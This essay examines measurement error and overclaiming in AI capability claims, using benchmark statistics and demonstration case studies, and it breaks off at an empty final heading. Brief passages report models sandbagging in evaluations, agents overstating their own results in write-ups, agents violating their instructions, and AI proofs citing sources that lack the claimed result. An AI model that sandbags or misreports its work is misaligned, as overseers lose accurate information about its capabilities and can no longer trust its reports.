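# Measurement error and overclaiming in assessments of AI capability progress

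## Scores, errors and claims

Assessments of AI progress estimate what AI systems can do and how quickly that is changing. The evidence comes from demonstrations of a system performing a task, benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers), and studies of people doing their work with and without AI. All of it contains measurement error, which is the gap between the measured value and the true one. A system's capability is what it can do on a stated kind of task under stated conditions. Overclaiming is stating more about that capability than the evidence supports, and underclaiming is stating less. People can overclaim from an accurate score or make a modest claim from a bad one, so the score and the claim need separate checks. These concerns are not new. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) gathered around 100 publications from 2014 to 2024 that deal mainly with the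 limits of benchmarking.

### From a run to a claim

A company might announce that its new model scored 75% on a programming benchmark where last year's model scored 60%, and conclude that AI has become a quarter better at programming and that programmers who use it will save about a quarter of their time. To reach that conclusion, someone had to run the model on the tasks, mark its answers and average the marks into a score, then interpret the score as ability, the change in ability as progress, and the progress as usefulness. An error at any of these steps carries through to all the later ones.

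A model writes software through a scaffold, the surrounding program that supplies tools, memory and instructions. Its result also depends on elicitation, the effort testers put into getting its best performance. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, measured how much the scaffold matters, using 30,859 runs from 22 benchmarks. They estimated how closely the rankings of the same models would match under two different scaffolds, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The estimates ranged from 0.151 on one benchmark to 0.852 on another. At the low end, changing the scaffold can change which model looks strongest. The company credited the 75% result to the model, but it reflects the model and the scaffold together.

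The grader, which may be a program, another model or a person, can mark a good answer wrong or a bad one right. It can also apply its rule correctly when the rule is a poor measure of what people want. For example, code may pass every automatic check even though no colleague would accept it. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) examines five widely used set-ups for testing agents, which are systems that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks. Nobody had assessed the grading in any of the five in a way that would let a reader convert a raw score into an estimate of capability. Without such an assessment, a score of 82% does not show that an agent has 82% of the intended capability, though the grader may still be excellent.

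Averaging a model's marks involves a choice about what the average is meant to measure. *New Report*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in February 2026, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, the success rate on the questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, the success rate on the wider population of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, because estimates of generalized accuracy have to allow for chance in which questions the test-makers picked.

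Treating a benchmark score as a measure of ability requires a theory of that ability, even if no one states it. Jo and Wilson (2025) observe in *Position* that people present benchmark results as direct measurements, when they are inferences that already assume some account of what it means to be capable at a task. Reynolds (2026) gives an example from law in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*. A model that answers questions about supplied legal texts might be good at legal reasoning in general, at answering questions when the text is supplied, or at spotting patterns in questions from familiar sources. The scored answers fit all three descriptions. The difference shows only when a lawyer asks for a memo that requires finding current authorities, and more questions of the old type may not settle which description was right. This is a problem of construct validity, the degree to which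 a test measures the ability people take it to measure.

Usefulness is even further removed from test scores. Vendors advertised legal-research tools as free of hallucinations (false or invented content) because the tools drew on retrieved documents. Reynolds cites a later evaluation that found hallucinations on more than 17% of queries. He argues more broadly that good evidence for each step does not automatically make good evidence for the whole. One team may show that a bare model does well on a legal test, and a law firm may show that its lawyers catch most errors in AI-drafted memos. These results can both be correct and still not support a joint conclusion, because the firm studied a product plus a reviewer instead of a bare model, and the studies share only the phrase "legal work".

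A failed step in the inference from scores to claims can affect some claims much more than others. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) warns that one failed step may invalidate an inference even if the others hold. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) builds a price index for AI services on a capability index, a single scale that combines many benchmarks, and checks the inferences from scores to index. The scoring step failed because some benchmarks worked differently for models that were released after the benchmark was published and so could have seen the questions. Removing the six suspect benchmarks from the ten that anchor the scale halved the typical estimate of how steeply price rises with capability, but barely changed the estimated capability gain of the models on sale.

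### Bias and chance

The vocabulary of measurement science has a distinction that helps here. The JCGM, the international committee that maintains the vocabulary, defines systematic error as the component that stays constant, or varies predictably, when someone repeats a measurement. This is bias. Random error, in the JCGM definition, varies unpredictably from one repeat to the next, and over endless repeats people generally assume that it averages to zero. For a test score the two add up like this:

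S = C + b + e

S is the observed score, C the system's true capability on the tested tasks, b the bias and e the error due to chance. The bias can be positive, as when the test questions were in the model's training data (contamination), or negative, as when a poor scaffold lowers a capable model's score. Most of e is sampling error, which comes from testing on a limited number of tasks or runs.

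Random error in a score is easier to estimate than bias. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a larger population. If each answer is either right or wrong, the standard error of a score s on n independent questions is √(s(1 − s)/n). A score of 75% on 100 questions has a standard error of 4.3 points and a 95% confidence interval of about 8.5 points either way. With 10,000 questions, the interval narrows to about 0.85 points either way. The formula does not include bias. If leaked questions make up the same share of both tests, they inflate both scores equally.

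Whether an error counts as bias or chance depends partly on what the tester varies. If a tester tries fifty scaffolds and averages the results, the effect of each scaffold is random error, but if the tester tries only one, its effect is a bias. Hardy and colleagues took most of their data from a leaderboard with two or three scaffolds per benchmark. They found that with so few scaffolds, adding even infinitely many similarly constructed tasks would raise the reliability of a model ranking by at most 0.097, on a scale that ends at 1.

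### Progress as a difference between scores

Progress is the gap between an earlier score and a later one, so the equation for it comes from subtraction:

S₂ − S₁ = (C₂ − C₁) + (b₂ − b₁) + (e₂ − e₁)

A benchmark with a lenient grader can overstate every model's ability by the same amount and still measure improvement correctly, because a constant bias cancels when one year's score is subtracted from the other's. If the bias grows between the two years, all of that growth appears as progress.

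In the earlier example, a company's score rose from 60 to 75. If bias added 2 points to the old score and 8 to the new one, perhaps because the questions had circulated online for another year, then, ignoring chance, true capability rose from 58 to 67. That is a gain of 9 points rather than 15, so two fifths of the apparent progress came from measurement error.

A bigger test would not have helped, and it would have made the confidence interval more misleading. Miller calculates the standard error of the difference between two independent scores as the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. With 100 questions in each year, the 95% interval for the company's gain runs from about 2 points to about 28, which includes the true gain of 9. With 1,000 questions in each year, it narrows to about 11 to 19, which excludes the true gain.

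Subtracting the change in bias can also show that a model improved more than its score did. If the company had tested last year's model in a good scaffold and this year's in a crude one, bias might have gone from plus 2 to minus 4, and the same 15-point rise in score would have meant a true gain of 21 points.

This is a simplification, because biases do not strictly add on a percentage scale. A system already at 97% cannot gain 8 more points. Hardly anyone knows b, either. The JCGM notes that people can correct for a systematic error once they know it, so most of the practical work is in estimating it, for instance by giving the same model fresh questions of the same type and difficulty.

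### Overclaiming without lying

People at the company could have overclaimed without lying, which requires saying something you believe to be false. Overclaiming only requires saying more than the evidence supports, and a sincere engineer who never thought to check for leaked questions could easily do that. Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, calls overclaiming a problem "whether intentional or not". Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, use the word "misrepresentation" for a pattern across thousands of academic papers, and add that they accuse no individual researcher of bad faith.

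Some people have reasons to overstate or understate AI progress. Developers sell the systems they test. They also keep much of what they know about training data and internal tests to themselves, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out in the second *International AI Safety Report*, a scientific review with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations. Investors who own shares in AI companies gain when others believe progress is fast, and investors who have bet against those companies gain when others believe it is slow. Journalists need a story, and a startling success or failure will do equally well. Bowman's example is a 2017 headline about Facebook shutting down a robot that had created its own language. Gringras and Salahshoor imagine the opposite kind of headline, "AI fails at clinical diagnosis", based on a test of one small, outdated model.

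Critics may have built a reputation on the limits of AI, or may hope that stressing its failures will discourage harmful uses. Safety advocates can have reasons to stress either strengths or weaknesses, because impressive capabilities make the danger look closer, while unreliable ones are an argument against putting a system in charge of anything. Such motives are a reason to check a claim, but not evidence that it is false.

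### Bowman on underclaiming

Samuel Bowman, then a language researcher at New York University, wrote his paper for colleagues who had grown wary of hype. He argued that many of them had overcorrected, and that the field was publishing false statements about the limitations of its best systems.

Bowman's leading example involves a sound result that was later cited as if it were current. In 2017 Jia and Liang showed that automatically added text could fool the best systems on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test, without fooling people. The strongest system Bowman lists from their study scored 81 on the ordinary questions and 39 on one altered set. By 2019 a newer model scored 69 on the same altered set, roughly halving the shortfall from a perfect score. Yet a prize-winning 2020 paper cited the 2017 result as evidence about "current deep learning systems". Bowman also sampled ten papers from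 a 2021 conference that analysed the weaknesses of language models. None studied a model released after summer 2019, and five studied only BERT, a model from 2018. BERT did slightly worse than chance on a test of commonsense reasoning where DeBERTa, a later model that researchers could easily have used instead, scored 96%.

Some test-makers choose questions because a particular model gets them wrong. That model necessarily scores zero, and similar models also score badly, whatever their ability, so the absolute score is useless as a measure of capability.

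Bowman argues that understating what AI systems can do causes harm both now and later. Researchers who want to stop a harmful deployment may be tempted to insist that the system does not work. But an operator who can see it working for his own purposes will stop listening, and will then also ignore accurate warnings about problems such as racial bias. In the longer term, a society that underrates present systems has little chance of planning for stronger ones. As a rule of thumb, Bowman recommends that anyone reporting a failure state what kind of model failed, whether it is much weaker than the current best, and whether the test was designed to trick it or a model like it. He defends applying the rule only to failures on the grounds that researchers tend to retest successes on each new generation of models but seldom retest failures.

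Hype is still a problem, and Bowman thinks it is probably worst in company publicity and the media. His example is a 2018 paper that claimed human parity in machine translation. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) says the claim looks much more reasonable in 2025, and uses it to show how underclaiming overlooks later improvement. That is true, but the 2018 paper still overclaimed, because the evidence available then did not support parity.

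To measure Bowman's problem on a large scale, Gringras and Salahshoor later identified 18,574 papers from 2022 to early 2026 that evaluate language models, and placed the tested models on a capability index. The median paper tested a model 10.45 points below the best one publicly available at the time, about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The gap was growing by 4.07 points a year. An estimated 52.5% of abstracts nonetheless stated their conclusions about "AI" as a category. The size of the gap is less certain than its direction, because most papers do not say when testing took place and Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate the date. Among the 746 papers that give a date and tested a model on the index, the median gap was 3.52 points, a third as large. Testing a weaker model does not make a finding wrong, as Gringras and Salahshoor point out, but only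 a rerun on a stronger model would show whether a reported failure persists.

### The evaluation gap

The *International AI Safety Report* uses the term "evaluation gap" to mean that a system's performance on tests before release does not reliably predict its usefulness or risk in the real world. Bengio and colleagues attribute the gap to benchmarks that fail to measure the ability they name, real use that differs from test conditions, and failures that no tester thought to look for. They cite a study in which models trained to sound warmer became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing false beliefs or giving unsafe medical advice, while their benchmark scores stayed much the same.

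Test results tend to overstate a system's practical value. Researchers at Princeton University told NIST that their study of 14 leading models was consistent with field reports of agents that disappoint after deployment, though they called their findings preliminary. Tests can also understate ability. Bengio and colleagues report experiments in which models performed worse in evaluations than elsewhere, a pattern known as sandbagging, and warn that dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected.

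Their report also lists tasks that most experts agreed AI could not perform, including mathematics problems that require novel insight. The list is based on evidence from before December 2025, and newer systems have already made the mathematics entry out of date. Anyone who quotes the list today as a description of current AI makes the mistake that Bowman found in papers that cited Jia and Liang.

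## What a demonstration shows

A single demonstration can disprove a claim that AI cannot do something. If a system proves a theorem that needed a new idea, AI can prove at least one such theorem, and failures on other problems do not change that. People overclaim when they also conclude from the demonstration that the system succeeds regularly, works without help, or would do as well on a task its makers had not picked.

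In *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao uses a template to show how much a claim of this kind can leave open: AI tools will soon do some research-level tasks in some fields of mathematics, at some expense, with some human supervision, at some success rate and to some standard of correctness and quality. A demonstration specifies the task and shows that the success rate is above zero. The audience has to guess at the rest unless the demonstrators publish how often the system failed, what help people gave it, why they chose that task and whether the result was new.

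### One success in k tries

If a system succeeds with probability p on each try, and the tries are independent, then all of k tries fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k

A system that succeeds 2% of the time has about an 87% chance of at least one success in 100 tries, because 0.98^100 is about 0.13. Its makers could film all 100 tries and release only the best, and the audience would see a system that works. Even 35 tries would give them a slightly better than even chance of a success.

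The audience sees a success and has to work backward to p, the system's chance of succeeding on each try. If the system succeeded on its only try, p is probably not tiny, because a system with p below 5% would do that less than one time in twenty. If the success came from 100 tries, the same standard rules out only values of p below about 0.05%. The film could be identical in both cases, but the lowest plausible success rate is nearly 100 times higher in the first.

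Real tries are seldom independent. A system might solve the same 2% of problems every time and never solve the rest. Retrying would not help, so a hundred tries at one randomly chosen problem would have only a 2% chance of producing a solution. One try at each of a hundred random problems would have an 87% chance of producing at least one. The developers could then truthfully say that the system solved a problem on its first try, and leave out the problems it failed. Developers make a similar selection when they test several variants of a model and publish the best one's score.

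A low success rate matters less when answers are easy to check. A method that works once in a hundred tries may still be useful if a computer can check each answer. But if an expert has to read all hundred, it may be quicker for the expert to solve the problem.

### The Gemini and Devin videos

In December 2023 Google released a video in which its Gemini model seemed to talk with a person, in real time, about drawings and objects in front of a camera. Google had given the model still frames from the footage and typed prompts. A note with the video disclosed that Google had cut the delays and shortened the answers, but viewers could not see the prompts. In one scene the model recognises a game of rock, paper, scissors from hand gestures, but the typed prompt, which Google published separately, included the hint that it was a game.

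In March 2024 the startup Cognition introduced Devin as the first AI software engineer, with a video that appeared to show it completing a paid job from Upwork, a site for freelancers. In April, Carl Brown, a programmer who runs the YouTube channel Internet of Bugs, compared the video with the job advertisement. The customer had asked for instructions for running a model on a rented cloud server, which Devin did not deliver. Some of the errors Devin fixed on screen were in code it had written itself. The video was evidence that Devin could write and repair some code, but not that it could do the job.

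### The ten Erdős problems

The mathematician Paul Erdős left more than a thousand problems scattered across papers and talks. Another mathematician, Thomas Bloom, collects them on a website that labels each one, roughly, as open or solved. In October 2025, a few posts on X turned a useful result about that website into a false claim about mathematics. eWeek's *Math-etic! GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* (2025) sets out the order of the posts.

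On October 12 Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, praised GPT-5 Pro's literature search, writing that the model had "solved" (his quotation marks) Erdős Problem 339 by finding a solution from 20 years earlier. The mathematician Mark Sellke later reported that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten problems "listed as open" and made substantial progress on eleven more. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, then announced that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems" and that all of them had been open for decades.

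Sellke's phrase "listed as open" accurately described Bloom's website, but Weil's "previously unsolved" was a false claim about the state of human knowledge. The word "found" made it easier to move from the first claim to the second, because a person can find a solution by looking it up in a library or by working it out.

Bloom called the announcement "a dramatic misrepresentation". He said that GPT-5 had found papers he did not know about, and that "open" on his site means only that he does not know of a paper that solves the problem. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called the episode embarrassing. *Did OpenAI's latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?* (Nusca, 2025) reports that the original post then disappeared and that OpenAI staff who had spread it apologised.

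Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney gave a more careful account the next month in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025). At the end of October, Bloom's site listed 685 of its 1,105 problems as open. They explain that in practice "open" means roughly that at least one professional mathematician searched the internet for a published solution and found none. The partial progress on ten other problems also came from existing papers, and the work turned up a misprint in the statement of one more.

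Searching the literature well is a real capability, and it is hard when the relevant papers are old and use different terms. The Decoder, a technology news site, noted that Tao saw such searches as the most immediate use of AI in mathematics. Bloom also thought the model's searches were impressive without embellishment. GPT-5 had done the literature search that Bubeck described, but Weil credited it with a different ability.

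### The Cursor browser

On January 14, 2026, Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, published a blog post about running hundreds of coding agents together on one project. As a test, the agents spent close to a week trying to build a web browser from scratch and wrote over a million lines of code. A programmer called embedding-shapes (2026) reviewed the post in *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* and found no statement that the browser worked. Cursor wrote of "real progress on ambitious projects" and embedded a video of pages on a screen.

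Michael Truell, Cursor's chief executive, went further on X. "We built a browser with GPT-5.2 in Cursor," he wrote, in a post quoted in The Register's *Cursor shows AI agents capable of shoddy code at scale*. He said the browser had three million lines of code and a "from-scratch" rendering engine (the part that turns a page's code into a picture), which included a custom virtual machine for JavaScript, the language of interactive web pages. He added that the browser "kind of works". The announcement drew over six million views, according to Goldman (2026) in *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI*. The headline of The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm tackles one of software's hardest problems* omits Truell's qualification and goes on to announce "a working browser".

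The code was public, so people tried to compile it into a program that a computer can run. One of them, embedding-shapes, got 34 errors, then worked back through the 100 most recent saved versions and could not find one that compiled cleanly. Cursor had supplied no instructions for building the browser.

On the forum Hacker News, nindalf concluded that the supposedly new browser was just calling code by humans, because it used html5ever and cssparser, which belong to the human-written browser engine Servo, and a package for QuickJS, an existing JavaScript engine. That conclusion was also an overclaim. Another commenter, replying to the Cursor engineer Wilson Lin (wilsonzlin), reported that the browser used Servo's code for reading HTML, matching style rules and some low-level structures, but that most of the page layout was new. The developer of Taffy, a layout library, confirmed that the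 browser used his code for two modern kinds of layout and said that the older kinds seemed to be custom.

Lin answered that the software directing the agents sometimes left the code in an incomplete state, and he released a newer version that compiled. Posting as wilsonzlin, he also agreed that the agents should have written some of the borrowed components themselves, and began to replace them. He maintained that the JavaScript virtual machine was custom, but said it was being developed from a copy of his own earlier project. One commenter asked whether an agent or a person had repaired the build. Others found a repair in which Cursor's agent had taken part, along with changes under several user names, but this did not establish whether a person had helped, which is an important gap in a claim about agents working alone.

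Simon Willison, an independent programmer who writes widely read notes on AI tools, tried the new version on January 19. In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, a note with the same title as Cursor's post, Willison (2026) reports that he followed the new instructions and got a working window. Google's home page looked mostly right, apart from badly styled buttons and a huge plus sign near one of them. His own site was legible, but a quotation mark repeated in the wrong places. Willison found this very impressive. Earlier that month he had predicted that someone would build a browser mostly with AI by 2029, and he now thought his date might have been three years too late.

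Lin gave Willison more details in an interview four days later, summarised in *Wilson Lin on FastRender* (Willison, 2026). JavaScript did not work yet, and an agent had switched it off. The agents had chosen nearly all the borrowed components, because Lin had never specified which parts they should write. Cursor had also let them save code with small errors, because making some 2,000 agents wait for a clean build each time would have slowed them all down. Lin said that the error rate stayed stable and that nobody had intended the browser for real use. These details explain much of what embedding-shapes found, but they came nine days after the announcement.

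The design also had problems that a working build did not fix. One browser developer wrote on Hacker News that the way the program drew pages did not follow web standards and could never support a real browser. Oliver Medhurst, a former Mozilla engineer, told The Register that it was impressive for agents to manage so much code at all, even poorly, but that the Servo and Ladybird engines each did much more with about a million lines.

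The amount of code turned out to be weak evidence of what the agents had achieved. embedding-shapes was annoyed enough to build a rival browser by directing a single agent for three days. It came to 20,000 lines, while *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch* (Willison, 2026) gives 1.6 million for Cursor's. It used no outside Rust libraries, although it relied on the operating system to draw text and images. Willison opened his site in it and found everything in the right place except one missing picture. He had assumed that such a project would need a swarm of agents and millions of lines. Cursor's demonstration had therefore overstated what its swarm had finished and left people underestimating what one agent and one skilled engineer could do.

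### Later successes

AI solved an open problem soon after the Erdős episode, so that episode should not be read as evidence that it couldn't. In January 2026 GPT-5.2 Pro proved several problems from Bloom's list, and Harmonic's AI system Aristotle translated the proofs into Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes these problems as low-hanging fruit. Problem 728 was open but minor, and Problem 397 turned out to be a question from the 2012 test that China used to pick its International Mathematical Olympiad team. The Lean check could not have revealed that earlier source, because it only tests whether a proof is correct.

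In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, which Erdős posed in 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, The Decoder reported that month in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026) lists the problem as number 90 in Bloom's collection. Within about seven months of Weil's post, then, OpenAI could truthfully say that it had settled a famous problem from the same list. As with the 2018 claim of human parity in translation, the later success does not make the original post accurate.

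In July a counterexample from Anthropic's model Fable showed that the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra, is false in three or more dimensions. Tao observed in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026) that the counterexample takes very little time to verify and that brute force would have been highly unlikely to find it. Scott Aaronson reported in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) that OpenAI had released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture that month, along with a version for Lean. The conjecture concerns how closely computers can approximate the answers to hard optimisation problems.

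The number of failed attempts does not affect whether these theorems are true. Even if a model had failed a thousand times before disproving the Jacobian conjecture, the conjecture would still be false. Failures matter for estimating how much the next result will cost, or how likely the same system is to solve another problem.

Other people can check a software demonstration by running the software, even though it comes without a proof. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), Jarred Sumner described porting Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript, to the programming language Rust. The original had about 535,000 lines, and the port took 11 days using Claude, Anthropic's model. Sumner disclosed that one engineer supervised Claude. Anthropic has owned Bun since December 2025, so he had a reason to present Claude well. But Bun's code is public, and programmers who doubt the result can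 build it and test it on their own projects.

Porting a program is easier in one respect than writing a new one, because the old program shows what the new one has to do. Cursor's agents had public web standards but no finished design to copy. The Bun port is therefore better evidence that agents can rewrite a large program than that they can design one.

### Counting attempts and checking the literature

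A few months after Weil's post, Google DeepMind published a screening of Bloom's list that included the missing counts. Hou, Gukov and colleagues (2026) ran Aletheia, a research agent that uses Gemini Deep Think, on 700 problems labeled "open". Their paper, *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, reports that Aletheia produced 212 candidate solutions, which human experts then examined. The paper lists 13 problems as addressed. Eight already had solutions in the literature, and the solutions to the other five seemed to be new.

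Five out of 700 is about 0.7%. If each problem had that chance independently, a team that screened the whole list would find at least one new solution more than 99% of the time. The team could truthfully have announced just one of the five. With the denominator, readers also learn that the agent did not solve most of the list and that most of its candidate solutions did not count.

Even so, 13 out of 700 is not a success rate, as *From Solvers to Research* (2026) points out. The 13 include both proofs and successful literature searches, and the 700 is based on the website's labels, since nobody had checked that every problem was open. Aletheia also attempted some problems more than once. According to *Agent Solves Stubborn Math Problems*, the agent starts a new solution when its checking component finds a critical flaw, and it continues until the checker accepts one or it reaches a limit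 on model calls. A full account of k would include those restarts. The same article counts four new solutions, so the number of successes also varies by source.

The eight old solutions show why any claim to have solved an open problem needs a literature check. The check has to cover the exact statement and close variants, in whatever terms earlier mathematicians used. *OpenFrontiers* (2026), a collection of open research problems, rechecked its entries and removed one because the answer was already in the literature. It moved four others out of the open set because someone had resolved them during 2026. AI agents did much of this auditing, which is the work GPT-5 had done for Bloom's list.

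Such checks can find an earlier solution but cannot prove that none exists. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* lists open problems that mathematicians report resolving with AI. It treats the list as evidence about the kinds of claims people make, not as a definitive count of solved problems.

### First Proof

A demonstrator who picks the problem after seeing the results can pick a flattering one. In February 2026, eleven mathematicians tried to prevent this with *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg et al., 2026), which published ten questions from their own research. They had already answered each question but had not put the answers online. Before inviting others to try, they posted encrypted copies, which kept the answers from AI systems while committing the mathematicians to their claim that they had them.

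This first batch was more an experiment than a test. Participants ran their own systems, and nobody verified that the systems had worked without help. In the organisers' preliminary trials, the best public models struggled with many of the questions when given one attempt at each. Abouzaid and colleagues chose not to retry questions or discuss the answers with the models, though they expected that doing so would have produced better answers. Their trials are therefore little evidence of what a mathematician could get from the same models in an afternoon of conversation.

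For the second batch, the organisers ran every system themselves. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three academic scaffolds that call public models. Each system had 24 hours to answer ten new problems with no human contact. The systems produced 39 solutions instead of 40 because of a technical fault. About 30 specialists then refereed the solutions under animal code names, much as they would for a journal.

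Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing solution, meaning one that was essentially flawless or needed only minor corrections. For two others, the best submission needed major repairs. No system made substantial progress on the remaining problem, which was in metric geometry.

Seven is the combined total for four systems, so reporting the result as "AI solves 70% of research problems" could overstate what any one system can do. If each system had a 30% chance of solving each problem, independently of the others, at least one would solve a given problem 76% of the time. The real successes overlapped, with three systems solving the same problem in discrete geometry, so this calculation only illustrates how far a combined total can exceed any one system's score.

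The choice of problems had the opposite effect. The organisers first tried candidate problems on several strong models, with a 30-minute limit, to find ones that a standard approach or a closely related published proof would not solve. None of those models solved any of the final ten. A mathematician's ordinary working questions would include easier ones, so the same systems would probably do better on them.

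The contributors also wrote down in advance what a solution would mean. Richard Schwartz, who set the discrete geometry problem, had recently published a proof of a related conjecture about paper Möbius bands. He predicted that a good graduate student who knew that proof could solve the new problem fairly quickly, but that someone who didn't know it might need years. All three successful systems adapted his proof, and some of the solutions borrowed his wording line by line without citing him. On the problem in stochastic equations, one system found a correct approach that differed from the human one and impressed the referees. Both problems count equally towards the seven, so the difference between these achievements appears only in the contributors' statements and the referees' reports.

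### When agents report on their own work

The First Proof referees noticed that the AI solutions tended to explain the routine steps meticulously but gave little detail on the hardest ones, sometimes citing papers that did not contain the result in question. A specialist can catch this in a proof, but it is harder to catch when an agent has designed and run an experiment and written the only account of what happened.

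Whether agents can do AI research affects forecasts of progress and AI companies' estimates of how much faster their own research has become. Epoch AI, a research group, tested this in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) by asking two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. Each could run thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both overstated their results in their write-ups. Epoch could tell because it could compare the results with the human method, but a company using an agent on a new question would have no such comparison. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already had knowledge of the method, so their results are weaker evidence of invention.

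One safeguard is to have something other than the author repeat the work. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, Fujimura (2026) built a system in which a model from a different family reruns each study from its records before the agent revises the paper. Fujimura also reports every run, unlike earlier demonstrations in which people selected the outputs to show. All five runs produced a paper whose results others can recompute. Outside AI reviewers, which read only the papers, judged them at or near the standard of a workshop, a smaller and less selective meeting than a main conference. People gave no research input during those runs, but they had used 13 development runs to settle on the sentence or two that set the research area. Changes to that wording coincided with large shifts in what the agents studied.

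In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents two research questions from unpublished conference submissions, so that the agents could not recall or look up the results. The original authors, who knew the answers, reviewed the agents' papers. The agents did all the engineering on both projects, but the reviewers rejected both papers. Kirgis and colleagues also found in the complete logs that agents had violated their instructions, and they published the logs and reviews.

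Two projects are too few to show that agents cannot do such research. An agent with a 78% chance of success on each project would still fail both about 5% of the time, and an agent with a lower chance would fail both more often. The logs and reviews are more informative than the number of failures because they show where each project went wrong.

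## Which scores developers choose to report

When an AI company releases a model, it publishes a table of benchmark scores, often before anyone outside the company can run the model. The company decides which benchmarks to include, which variant of the model to test, and which rivals and settings to compare it with. These choices can make the table misleading even if every score is correct.

If two models are equally good and chance alone decides which one leads on each of 20 benchmarks, each developer has about a 98% chance of leading on at least six. A developer that reports only six of its wins can make its model look better on every benchmark shown, and the rival's developer can usually do the same with six others. This distortion is a selection effect, which arises because the reported scores differ systematically from the unreported ones.

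Models that score well on one benchmark tend to score well on others, so a much weaker model would lose on nearly all of them, and its developer would have few favorable comparisons to choose from. Selective reporting therefore matters most when models are close in capability.

### Benchmarks with one user

Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, recorded the benchmarks that 11 prominent developers highlighted in their 2025 release announcements. They counted 231 benchmarks across 139 releases. Of these benchmarks, 146 (63.2%) were cited by only one developer, and 89 appeared in only one release. The most common was AIME 2025, a set of problems from an American school mathematics competition, which appeared in 46.8% of the announcements. The tenth most common appeared in 24.5%.

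Companies may present the same benchmark as evidence of different abilities. LiveCodeBench was designed to test coding, but only 53.7% of the announcements that cited it described it that way. Some developers classified it as a reasoning benchmark, and xAI moved it from "Coding" to "Cost-efficient Intelligence" between releases. Developers also cited 36 benchmarks that they had wholly or partly created, including ten from OpenAI. A company may build its own test because no existing one covers what its model does, but it then sets both the questions and the standard for a good answer.

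Baack and colleagues conclude that developers use benchmarks in these announcements as "flexible narrative devices" to tell a story of progress. Their counts are good evidence that releases are hard to compare, but weaker evidence about why, because image models and coding models need different tests and every new benchmark has only one user at first. They also left out model cards, the longer technical documents in which companies often publish more results. They could not see scores that companies measured but did not publish, so the counts cannot show how often companies hide bad results.

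Readers can still often find a shared test for comparing two releases, since 74.5% of the announcements cited at least one of the five most popular tests of general knowledge. A model's faults are harder to find, because none of the 231 benchmarks measured bias, potential harms or safety problems, which developers usually cover in model cards.

### Rivals and settings

A developer's choice of which rival model to compare against can matter as much as its choice of benchmarks. *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?*, by the safety researcher Lawrence Chan, examines several releases from before July 2024. In one, Anthropic compared Claude 3 Opus's scores with those OpenAI had published for the original GPT-4 in March 2023. When Opus was released, OpenAI was already offering GPT-4 Turbo, which beat Opus on more than half of the benchmarks with scores for both. Anthropic did mention higher GPT-4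 scores in a footnote. Chan, who had used both companies' models, still thought Opus slightly better than any GPT-4 of the time, so Anthropic's conclusion was probably right even though the comparison was poor.

OpenAI's announcement of GPT-4o compared scores from tests that used different prompts. OpenAI reported that GPT-4o scored 88.7% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test that covers 57 academic subjects, when prompted to reason step by step. Its rivals were tested without that prompt. When OpenAI tested GPT-4o the same way as its rivals, the model scored 87.2%, which reduced its lead over Opus (86.8%) from 1.9 points to 0.4. The caption disclosed how OpenAI had prompted GPT-4o but did not make clear that the rivals had been prompted differently.

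Meta released Muse Wonder on October 12, 2026, reporting a higher score on the software benchmark SWE-Marathon than OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Huxiu's *Meta发布Muse Wonder后实测翻车* (2026), an article on a Chinese business news site, points out that GPT-6 Astra ran in OpenAI's Codex and Claude in Anthropic's Claude Code, so the ranking compares each model together with its scaffold. Customers may want that comparison, but it cannot show which model is better apart from its scaffold. The article also describes an outside test in which Muse Wonder failed to make a lava lamp, though a single failure on a task the tester chose is no better evidence than a score on a benchmark Meta chose.

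Companies can also make choices that understate what a model can do. Chan's example is OpenAI's study of whether GPT-4 helped people plan a biological weapon. OpenAI split the task into five stages, and experts with access to GPT-4 did better at all five. OpenAI then applied a statistical correction meant for five separate questions and reported no significant effect. The correction raised the threshold for significance at each stage, which made a false alarm less likely but a real danger easier to miss. Chan argues that the stages were parts of one task and that combining them gave a significant effect.

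### The best of 27 variants

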